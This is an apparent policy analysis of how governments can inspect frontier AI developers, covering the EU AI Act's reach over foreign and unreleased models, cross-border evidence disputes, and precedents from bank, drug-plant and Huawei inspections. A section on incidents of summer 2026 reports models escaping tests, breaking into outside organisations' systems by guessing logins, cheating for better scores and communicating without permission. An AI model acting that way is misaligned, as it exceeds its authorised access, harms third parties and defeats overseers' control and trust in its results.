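The NSA has faced this choice before. It reportedly knew about a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and used it for spying. In 2017 hackers published a tool the agency had built to exploit the flaw, and other attackers used it in WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. The episode is also evidence for the ordinary security objection, because even an agency that specialises in secrecy lost control of a dangerous tool.

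Warner's Senate bill gives the testing a defensive purpose, but the section that requires developers to hand over the weights does not bar the NSA from using them for other purposes or set a deadline for deleting them. The bill would also open the NSA's testing facility to other federal agencies that pay their share of the costs, whether or not they regulate AI.

Developers have practical reasons to worry about giving the NSA their models. In March 2026 Anthropic tried to stop the US military from using its Claude models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The White House rejected any such limits and banned the military from using Claude at all. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a developer in that position could fear that an inspection law would give the military a model it had refused to supply on the military's terms. Foreign customers might also trust a model less if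 they knew that US intelligence agencies had its weights.

Giving the job to a civilian agency would reduce this conflict, but the agencies best able to guard weights from foreign spies are often the ones with the most use for them. Britain accepted a similar overlap when an arm of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, oversaw the centre that examined Huawei's telecom equipment. If Congress prefers the NSA, it could forbid any use of the weights except testing, set a deletion date, and keep the testers separate from the agency's hackers. An outside inspector would have to check that the NSA obeyed, because a developer can't see what happens to its model inside a classified building. Testing in a sealed environment would depend less on trust, since the NSA would never get its own copy of the weights.

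## The objections that the company is abroad or the model is unreleased

Most companies that train frontier models are American or Chinese, and they test their models and use them internally before selling them. They can therefore also refuse a European inspector by arguing that the regulator has no authority over a company based abroad, or over a model the company has not released.

### Three questions about a foreign company

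The objection that a company is abroad combines three questions:

1. Does the law apply to the company?
2. May the regulator demand material that the company keeps in another country?
3. Can the regulator do anything if the company refuses?

International law gives states a lot of freedom to make rules for foreigners whose business affects people on their territory, but very little freedom to enforce those rules abroad. A state may not send officials to search an office in another country without that country's consent. States disagree about written demands that cross a border.

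The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time as part of a business, even for free. OpenAI is covered because Europeans can use its models, and would be even without its Irish subsidiary. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that the regulator can act against developers based in the US.

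The Act's articles on requests for information and access to models make no exception for material outside the EU. A foreign provider must normally appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and gives it to the AI Office on request. A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. But the representative does not have to hold the weights, logs or internal messages, so the AI Office still depends on the company for those.

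If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and collect the money through the courts of EU countries, for example from the provider's European bank accounts. It can also order the provider to withdraw the model from the EU market. Neither measure needs an American court's approval. But a company with no assets in Europe could ignore the fine, and the Commission cannot block a website under the Act's articles on models.

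### Emails on a server in China

The clearest test of the second question is the case of Nuctech, a Chinese state-owned company that makes security-screening equipment. In April 2024 the European Commission inspected Nuctech's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the Commission investigate whether money from foreign governments distorts competition in the EU. The inspectors asked for the mailboxes of the subsidiaries' staff, which the group kept on servers in China.

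Nuctech refused. According to Wolters Kluwer, it said that its parent company owned the servers and that Chinese law forbade it to hand over the data. A company that obstructs such an inspection risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

The subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend it in the meantime. They cited China's laws on data security, personal information and state secrets, according to JD Supra's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation*. In August 2024, the court's president refused to suspend the decision. Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) explains that there was no evidence that the subsidiaries could not access the data from Europe.

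The Vice-President of the Court of Justice also refused, in March 2025. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) says the subsidiaries had not shown serious and irreparable harm, because Chinese fines would cost them only money and they had too little evidence that they would face criminal penalties or lose their licences.

Neither ruling settled whether the demand was lawful. The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026, according to *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) by VBB, whose lawyers appeared at the hearing. The court had not ruled by mid-June. Simmons & Simmons expects the judgment to affect the Commission's investigations in other fields, perhaps including AI.

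The Foreign Subsidies Regulation covers information that the inspected company can access, wherever it is stored. If the court accepts this approach and applies it to AI, it will matter most for chatbots and other AI systems, because the AI Office can enter premises to inspect those. Officials inspecting a developer's Dublin office could ask for any internal messages that the staff there can open. The developer could stop its European staff from opening sensitive files, but that would make it harder for them to work with their colleagues in California. When the AI Office investigates a model, it writes to the provider directly, so it does not need a subsidiary with access, but it has to rely on the provider to search honestly.

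British courts have been less consistent. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not make KBR, an American engineering company with no business of its own in Britain, produce documents it held abroad. Three years later the Court of Appeal let the UK's competition authority demand documents from the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen. The two laws were worded differently, so a legislature that wants an AI regulator to be able to demand documents held abroad should say so clearly in the law.

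### Fines that are hard to collect

Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from billions of photographs on the internet. In May 2022 the UK Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete images of people in the UK. Clearview had no office in Britain, and its customers were police forces and other authorities outside the UK. A tribunal annulled the fine in 2023 because UK data protection law did not cover work for foreign governments.

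In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal disagreed. It held that UK law covered Clearview because its work related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, and that serving foreign governments did not exempt it. It had taken the regulator more than three years to establish that the law applied, and the tribunal sent the case back for a decision on Clearview's other objections.

This ruling would not help the AI Office much, because data protection law can cover a company that has no customers in the country, while the AI Act's rules on models apply only to models on the EU market. The Clearview case is more useful as a warning about enforcement. France fined the company €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million the next year because it had not shown that it was complying.

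Ofcom's dispute with 4chan, an American message board, is directly about a demand for information. 4chan has no staff or servers in Britain, but it told advertisers that 7% of its more than 20 million monthly visitors were there, according to court extracts in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). In April 2025 Ofcom demanded the written assessment of illegal content that the Online Safety Act required 4chan to make.

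4chan did not provide it. Ofcom fined the company £20,000 that October, then imposed daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000 for other violations, including a lack of age checks. By then 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in Washington.

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan and Kiwi Farms' case against Ofcom, the UK regulator, on 15 September 2026, as Curcio (2026) reports in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*. US law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits. It makes an exception for commercial activity, but Contreras found that Ofcom was acting as a regulator. He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment.

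4chan lost the case but may have got most of what it wanted. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the judge as saying that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and do not necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties at all. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and the judge's remarks do not bind other courts, but Ofcom seems to take the problem seriously. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told Parliament in October that if foreign courts get in the way, at some point "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money."

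By then, companies had paid only two of Ofcom's eleven fines under the Act, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. Of the sites that had not paid, four had blocked British users and three were still running unchanged.

Frontier developers have more to lose than 4chan because they sell to European companies and usually have offices and staff in Europe. They are more like Meta, TikTok and X, which went to the High Court to challenge Ofcom's demands for data on harmful content and lost on 30 October (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). Meta is also contesting fines based on worldwide revenue (Law360, *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*). Open refusal seems to be rare even among smaller American sites. Byrne says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms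 and that only four, all his clients, refused.

Two bills in the US Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign regulators over what the bills' supporters call censorship. A developer using such a law against the AI Office would probably have to explain how a request for safety tests amounts to censorship.

### When another country forbids an answer

Sometimes a company's home government does not want it to cooperate. On 7 April 2026 China adopted a regulation against what it considers improper uses of foreign law. It first used the regulation in May, in the Nuctech case, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech as "Unjustified"* (2026). The Justice Ministry announced that nobody may carry out the EU's measures or help to do so, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A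 Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*. China's commerce ministry also complained that the EU had forced Chinese banks to cooperate.

A company that obeys the EU can now be fined and banned from doing business with Chinese organisations, and anyone who loses money because it obeyed can sue it in China. The company can ask China's Justice Ministry for an exemption. But if the ministry refuses, the company cannot use China's ban on obeying the EU as a defence in Europe, as Mei (2026) explains in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*. Companies that do business in the EU cannot normally rely on another country's law to excuse a violation of EU law.

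China could issue a similar ban if the AI Office asked a Chinese developer for its training records. The AI Office could still test many of the leading Chinese models, because their developers let anyone download the weights, but it would have no similar way to get the records.

An American developer could also face conflicting orders from two governments. No general US law forbids companies from answering foreign regulators, but the government can restrict exports, as it did in its June 2026 order to Anthropic over Mythos 5. If the EU's AI Office had ordered Anthropic to provide access to the model that week, the company could not have obeyed both orders. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent violations, and fines must be proportionate, so Anthropic would have had a reasonable case for a small fine or none.

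US courts are not very sympathetic to foreign bans on giving evidence either. In Aérospatiale (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law against giving evidence for foreign lawsuits did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce it. American courts still weigh the other country's interests before deciding.

### Source code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code, and a foreign developer might ask its own government to invoke one. The US-Mexico-Canada agreement, in force since 2020, forbids each country from requiring access to the source code of another member's companies as a condition of selling or using their software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in that code.

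An exception in the same agreement lets regulators and courts order a company to preserve its source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, as long as they protect the code from unauthorised disclosure.

The word "specific" in the agreement could cause trouble for a law that requires code from every developer before release. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make developers provide code on request before they could release a large model. If a Canadian company trained a model that big, Canada could complain that the demand was a condition of sale. The US could reply that it was examining one particular model. Senator Warner's bill, which calls for weights and the software needed to run them, might raise less of a problem. Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, and the agreement doesn't mention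 them.

A source code clause does not help OpenAI, Anthropic or Google against the AI Office, because no trade agreement between the EU and the US contains one. The EU's agreements with Japan and the UK do contain such clauses, each with its own exceptions. In October 2023 the US stopped supporting a source code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to keep its freedom to regulate technology companies.

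### Threats of tariffs

A simpler way for the US government to help its companies is to threaten trade retaliation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. That December the US Trade Representative threatened restrictions on European service companies and named possible targets including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. A 1974 trade law allows such measures against foreign practices that the government finds unreasonable and harmful to US commerce.

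A tariff threat gives a company no defence in an EU court, but it could influence the Commission, which decides which cases to open and how large a fine to impose. Such threats have not stopped the Commission altogether, since it fined X in December 2025 and sent its first AI Act requests in August 2026, but nobody outside the Commission can tell which cases it decided not to open.

Retaliation could also hurt European businesses that have nothing to do with AI. A dispute about test logs could lead to a tariff on wine, and governments of wine-producing countries might then press the Commission to settle. This seems a more serious threat to inspection than most of the legal objections.

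### Leaving the market

A foreign company can also stop serving the country. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the Italian ban.

For a large developer, leaving the EU would probably cost more than a fine. A company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, including $7.5 billion from the EU, would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. If a fifth of its EU revenue is profit, it would lose the same amount in one year outside the EU, and its rivals would take its customers in the meantime. Leaving makes more sense for a company that earns little in the EU or would rather lose the market than hand over its weights.

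Leaving does not protect the company from fines for earlier violations either.

A withdrawal would also hurt the EU. European companies that had built products on the model would have to find another, and security agencies could lose a tool for finding flaws in their own networks. The AI Office would lose most of its power over the company, but the model could still do harm in Europe. Taking a dangerous toy off the European market protects children there, whereas a model with strong hacking abilities can attack a hospital in Lyon from a server in California even if no one in Lyon can subscribe to it.

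### The incidents of summer 2026

In 2026, several models reached outside organisations while their developers were still testing them. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Its full report, published on 26 August, describes models that ran with reduced safeguards and showed four kinds of unwanted behaviour, including cheating for a better score and communicating without permission, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis.

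Anthropic also disclosed three break-ins by its models, and Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model found information online and guessed login details, apparently treating the companies as part of the test.

These are the companies' own accounts, and OpenAI's may leave out something important. According to 虎嗅网, safety experts found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communication in May but let the training continue. The Next Web quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complaining that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack "from a corporate blog."

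The AI Office has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, but the AI Act may not cover what happened.

### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The argument that it doesn't starts from the idea that the Act regulates products. It has three steps:

1. The duties to assess risks and report incidents fall on the provider of a general-purpose AI model.
2. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.
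3. The incidents happened during testing, so the companies had no duties under the Act for those models.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before release. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) distinguishes this exemption, which covers research aimed at a product, from the one for scientific research. Frontier developers will usually have to rely on the product exemption, which ends when the model goes on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

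The Commission replied that the duties on risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from a very large amount of data.

The Act gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that may come from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. That requirement would be strange if the Act did not yet apply to models in training.

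But under the Commission's reading, the research exemption would cover very little. An intermediate reading avoids this problem. The duties would take effect when the company releases the model, and the company would then have to show that it had managed the risks during development. The AI Office could examine the tests afterwards but could not intervene during them. This reading probably fits the text best, although it is the least useful in an emergency.

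The Commission could also try to get around the exemption by arguing that the companies were testing in the real world, which the exemption does not cover. MLex (2026) says it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed environment. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and no company intended its model to attack third parties. The Commission's argument would be stronger if the company had deliberately connected the test to the live internet.

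The Commission could also argue that the model was already on the market. Its guidelines of July 2025 treat later versions that a provider develops from the same pre-training run as the same model. If the agent that attacked Hugging Face came from the same run as a model that OpenAI was already selling, the exemption might have ended months before. This reading could also explain how the Commission treats an incident in May in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. Soares writes that the EU has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required, and OpenAI would have had that duty only if the Act applied to the model.

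### Models that stay inside the company

A company may also train a model and never sell it, using it only to write code or do research. The table shows what each reading would mean.

| Reading | Model in testing before release | Model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| The Act covers products only | No duties until release | No duties |
| Duties begin at release but cover development | The AI Office can examine the tests after release | No duties unless internal use counts as placing the model on the market |
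| The Commission's reading | Duties from the start of pre-training | Duties if the company plans a release, or if internal use counts as placing the model on the market |

A recital, part of the Act's introductory text, states that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, the Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or affects the rights of people in the EU.

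On that view, a model that answers questions about the staff canteen is exempt, while one that checks every answer a chatbot gives to European customers is probably covered, because the company could not provide the chatbot without it. A model that designs the company's next model is harder to classify. The company might say that the model has no customers and that human researchers could do the same work more slowly. The AI Office could reply that the next product depends on it. If the model escaped and copied patients' records from a European hospital, it would clearly have affected people's rights, but the harm would already have happened.

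A recital can help a court interpret the law but cannot create a duty by itself. The guidelines do not bind the courts either. A company that wanted to keep its most capable model away from the AI Office would therefore have a reason to delay releasing it. Officials would then know less about unreleased models than about released ones, even though the unreleased models may worry them more.

The AI Office can partly get around this by asking about a company's general practices. In its first requests, it asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot escape from, according to Constantin. A company that sells one model has to explain how it manages that model's risks, and its explanation may reveal how it handles the risks of its other models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which includes commitments to reassess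 risks after serious incidents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that officials check whether the companies are keeping those commitments.

American states have dealt with internal use more directly. California already requires companies to summarize the risks of internal use, and 虎嗅网 reports that a company can fall under Illinois's law by developing a model as well as by deploying one.

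Only the EU's courts can settle what the AI Act's exemption means. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered the Commission's requests, so those requests are unlikely to lead to a ruling. A company could raise the question sooner if the Commission issued a formal decision ordering access to an unreleased model or fined the company for the summer's incidents. Stanciuc reports, citing people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

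A judgment could take years. Meta waited three years for the General Court to rule on the Commission's search terms, and then appealed. The EU's legislators could amend the exemption faster, since they adopted the Digital Omnibus about eight months after the Commission proposed it. But a Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, so the Commission may not propose a change soon.

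## How banks, telecom suppliers and drug makers are inspected

Most powers to inspect AI companies are too new to have much of a track record. Governments have inspected banks, drug makers and telecom companies for much longer. In those industries, inspectors with very deep access have found serious problems but have sometimes failed to get them fixed.

### Bank examiners and their access

Federal examiners have inspected US national banks since the 1860s. The law, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, allows "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and lets examiners question its officers and agents under oath. The examiners work for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and can inspect a bank without suspecting it of wrongdoing. Another law requires a full on-site examination at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller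 banks in good health. The Federal Reserve has similar powers over state-chartered banks that join its system.

Bank examiners usually ask for documents before they arrive. They then read loan files, interview managers and check whether the bank's estimates of risk are sensible. They rate the bank from 1 to 5 on six subjects, including its capital, its management and its ability to meet withdrawals. If they find a weakness, they can issue a formal finding, often called a "matter requiring attention", that requires the bank to fix it. A bank that doesn't can face a public order, a fine or the removal of its managers.

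Banks rarely refuse to cooperate. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime, and regulators can ultimately end a bank's deposit insurance, without which few customers would leave their money there. A bank can appeal a finding within the agency, but it usually can't get a court to review one until the agency issues a formal order.

Both the examiner and the bank have to keep an examination secret. An examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers can go to prison, and a bank may not publish its own rating, even a good one. Secrecy encourages bankers to be candid and makes a critical report less likely to cause a run. But it also means depositors and investors can't press a bank to fix problems they don't know about.

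A 2006 US federal law lets a bank give its regulator confidential legal advice and still withhold that advice from everyone else. Without this rule, people suing the bank might be able to demand any legal advice its examiners had read. AI developers lack this protection. If a developer gave a US agency its lawyers' advice about a risky release, it would have to argue that the agency had forced it to do so in order to withhold the advice from others.

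The OCC has traditionally kept examiners in the offices of its largest banks all year. These examiners get to know the bank well, but they don't always act on what they learn. At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The OCC's own review in 2017 found that its staff knew in January 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about these sales practices, but found no evidence that they had followed up.

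British regulators make more use of outside experts. Under a 2000 law, the UK's financial regulators can require a report on a bank from a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the report must cover, and either appoints the expert itself or approves one the bank has chosen. The bank pays in both cases.

An expert's report doesn't always lead to a penalty. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had the consulting firm Promontory examine how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling business customers. Promontory had all the access it needed and found widespread inappropriate treatment. The FCA published only a summary, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018. The FCA then announced that it would not discipline the bank, largely because most of the lending was outside its rules.

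### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insured limit, so customers had good reason to pull their money out at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

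Federal Reserve supervisors already knew about many of the bank's weaknesses. A Federal Reserve review shows that they had issued 54 findings since 2019 and that 31 findings were still open at the end of 2022. That was about three times as many as at similar banks, according to News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*.

The Federal Reserve (2023) first blamed Silicon Valley Bank's directors and managers for failing to manage the bank's risks. It also criticised its own supervisors, who did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and did not do enough to make it fix the problems they did identify. The Fed began work on an enforcement action in August 2022 but hadn't finished it when the bank failed, as News Sniffer reports from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

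An order in the autumn of 2022 might not have saved the bank, since interest rates had already risen and the bonds had lost value. But it could have pushed the bank to raise money several months earlier, while investors were calmer.

Reviewers also thought supervisors had looked at the wrong things. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make supervisors assess future risks as well as financial indicators. The bank had been profitable, and its official capital ratios looked healthy because the rules let it exclude most of its bond losses.

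Some people conclude from this that supervisors need to be quicker and tougher. Others conclude that supervisors issue too many findings about paperwork and procedure, which distract from the few problems that could make a bank fail. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed limiting formal findings mainly to practices that could cause material financial harm and to violations of banking law. Both groups assume that supervisors had enough access.

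### Drug plants and the refusal rule

Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can enter any American drug factory at reasonable times after showing their credentials and a written notice. The law requires neither suspicion of a violation nor a warrant, and lower courts have treated drug making as one of the closely regulated industries that officials can inspect without a warrant. For prescription drugs, inspectors can see production records, processes and controls, but generally not prices or financial data. Since 2012 the FDA has also been able to demand records from a drug maker before an inspection or instead of one.

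Inspectors check the plant against rules called current good manufacturing practice, which include requirements for equipment, hygiene, testing and record-keeping. At the end of the visit, they give a written list of problems to the company, which normally has 15 working days to reply. If the problems are serious, the FDA can send a public warning letter, or ask a court to halt production or authorize officials to seize the drugs.

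Since 2012, US law has treated a drug as adulterated if the owner or operator of the plant that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. Selling an adulterated drug is illegal, and the FDA does not have to show that any of the drug is contaminated or that anyone has become ill.

The FDA interprets refusal broadly in its guidance. A company might break the rule by rejecting a proposed inspection date without a good reason, or by stopping inspectors from taking photographs. In court, it could argue that it had not obstructed the inspectors or that they had asked for something the law doesn't cover, but proving that its drugs were pure would not be a defense.

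An inspector can't test every tablet, because testing destroys it. A few good samples are weak evidence about the rest of a batch if the plant doesn't clean its equipment or invents its test results. Much of the evidence that a drug is safe therefore comes from the plant's records and production line. A company that hides them leaves the regulator with little to rely on, even if its drugs are good.

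The refusal rule is also a stronger deterrent than most fines. A company might choose to pay a fine of 3% of turnover to hide something worse, but a drug maker that refuses an inspection of a plant loses all US sales of the drugs made there. US law forbids FDA staff to reveal trade secrets they learn during an inspection, so a company has less reason to refuse in order to protect them. The FDA publishes many of its findings after removing confidential details, which makes its inspections less secret than bank examinations.

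### Foreign plants and surprise visits

The FDA can't force a factory in India to admit its inspectors, but it can keep that factory's drugs out of the United States. When it puts a plant on an import alert, officials can detain the plant's shipments at the border without examining them. A shipment only has to appear adulterated, so a plant that refuses inspection can lose its American customers without a trial.

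Until recently, foreign plants received up to 12 weeks' notice of FDA inspections, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), while most surprise inspections took place in the US. Twelve weeks is enough time for a plant to clean its equipment and rewrite its records.

The FDA first tried unannounced foreign inspections in 2014 and stopped in 2015, according to Big Law Reporter's *FDA plans more surprise checks at overseas plants*. It tried again in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. NSF's *US FDA* (2025) gives the results up to May 2024:

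| Country | Pilot inspections | Unannounced | Share unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 114 | 94 | 82% |
| China | 28 | 16 | 57% |

Surprise inspections are harder in China, partly because inspectors may need visas, and the Chinese government learns from the applications that they are coming.

On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign plants that produce food, essential medicines and other medical products for Americans. The agency wanted foreign companies to face the same scrutiny as domestic ones. The announcement came a day after an executive order from President Trump (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*). The order was mainly meant to encourage drug manufacturing in the US, so the change served trade policy as well as safety. A foreign AI developer might be equally suspicious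 of an inspection programme that also helped its American competitors.

Under a mutual recognition agreement, the FDA can rely on EU countries' inspections of drug plants on their own territory, and EU authorities can rely on the FDA's. The FDA first had to assess whether each country's inspectors were good enough, and it finished doing this for the whole EU in July 2019. The agreement frees FDA inspectors to visit more plants in India and China, though the FDA can still inspect European plants itself.

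Even so, the FDA has struggled for years to inspect enough foreign plants. In 2007 the GAO estimated that the FDA would need more than 13 years to inspect each one once. Almost a decade later, the GAO found that about a third of the plants might never have had an FDA inspection. Inspections fell sharply during the Covid pandemic, and the GAO reported in 2024 that they were still more than a third below their 2019 level. It also found that the FDA was losing experienced investigators.

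Gaps in inspection can be deadly. In 2008 American authorities linked dozens of deaths to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner whose active ingredient came from a Chinese plant. The FDA had approved the plant as a supplier without inspecting it, because staff had confused it with a similarly named plant.

Thorough inspections can also lead to shortages. In late 2022, FDA inspectors visited an Indian plant that made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a cancer drug. They found bags of shredded quality records, and an employee had poured acid on some of the papers. The company stopped production, and many American hospitals ran short of the drug in 2023. A regulator that finds a serious problem at a plant like this has to weigh the risk of unsafe drugs against the risk of a shortage.

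### Huawei's source code

Inspecting telecom equipment is more like inspecting AI than inspecting banks or drug plants is, because inspectors have to understand very complicated software. In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff examined the equipment it sold to British telecom operators. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed their work and calls the evaluation centre a fundamental part of the government's arrangements with Huawei.

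These arrangements rested on an agreement rather than a statutory inspection power. Huawei could have refused to show its code, but it would probably have lost its British customers, since the government could advise operators to buy elsewhere.

Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's staff needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The centre had 39 employees at the end of 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre.

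Members of Parliament doubted that Huawei's UK evaluation centre could be independent. A parliamentary committee recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff, according to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). The government left the staff on Huawei's payroll but created an oversight board in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre later chaired the board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair.

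The centre's hardest task was to prove that it was examining the right code. Engineers write software as source code, which people can read, and another program turns it into a binary, the version that runs on the equipment. An inspector who has read the source code still needs to know that it produced the binary in the network. To check this, the centre built the product from the source code and compared the result with the version that Huawei shipped. Engineers call a match "binary equivalence".

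The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because Huawei had been sending only part of the code. Huawei promised in 2016 to provide all of it, and appears to have done so since 2017, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020). But Huawei's process for building its software was so complicated that the centre still had trouble reproducing the results. The Board concluded in its 2019 report that it was "not possible to be confident" that the code the centre had examined was precisely what ran in British networks.

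By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds, but each match required special work outside Huawei's normal process. Huawei promised to provide matching code for all officially released versions of the network equipment it sold in the UK from December 2020. Getting that far had taken ten years, with a cooperative company and expert inspectors.

In 2018 the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The HCSEC Oversight Board blamed these on poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. But a hostile state could still exploit an accidental flaw just as well as a deliberate one, and it would be hard to find one deliberate flaw among hundreds of accidental ones.

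Huawei's repairs sometimes caused new problems. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for fixed-line networks. Huawei fixed them on time but also added a command that switched off other protections. The HCSEC Oversight Board said this showed "a complete lack of security awareness."

The centre's work was therefore most useful to operators, who learned which weaknesses they had to protect against. It did much less to improve Huawei's products. In 2020, the HCSEC Oversight Board acknowledged progress on several specific problems but found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. The board could only report its limited confidence in the equipment and advise the government.

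Even a cooperative company could limit the centre's work. In 2020 a contractual matter restricted which products the NCSC could choose to examine, and Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late. The board decided that the late deliveries had not affected the centre's work, but insisted that the NCSC be free to choose the products.

American sanctions also made inspection harder. In 2019 the US put Huawei's British business, including the centre, on a trade blacklist, and the centre then had difficulty buying testing tools. Huawei moved it into a separate company in November 2020 to get it off the list. Tighter sanctions were also forcing Huawei to redesign its products without American technology, and the NCSC doubted that it could properly assess the new versions. The UK government had tolerated hundreds of known flaws in Huawei's equipment, but in July 2020 it decided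 to remove Huawei from British 5G networks by the end of 2027 because its inspectors might not be able to understand the redesigned products.

### Ofcom's powers over telecom operators

The UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 puts security duties on the operators that run networks and gives Ofcom the power to inspect those operators. The Act's general security duties do not apply to suppliers such as Huawei, so operators have to check their suppliers' equipment themselves.

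Ofcom can demand any information that it considers necessary for its work. It can also send an operator an assessment notice, which the statute describes in *Power of OFCOM to give assessment notices*. The notice can require the operator to:

- run specified tests on its network, or have someone else run them
- let officials enter business premises, watch operations and examine equipment
- provide copies of documents and explain them
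- make staff available for interviews, if they are willing

Under the *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021*, Ofcom can require a test that might damage the network, but only if the test uses techniques that a real attacker might use. The operator must cooperate with the assessment and pay Ofcom's reasonable costs.

An operator that appeals against an assessment notice normally doesn't have to comply until the appeal ends. But Ofcom can issue an urgent notice that takes effect sooner, and the operator then has to ask a court for relief. The normal rule is much more generous than EU law, under which an AI provider usually has to give access while its case continues.

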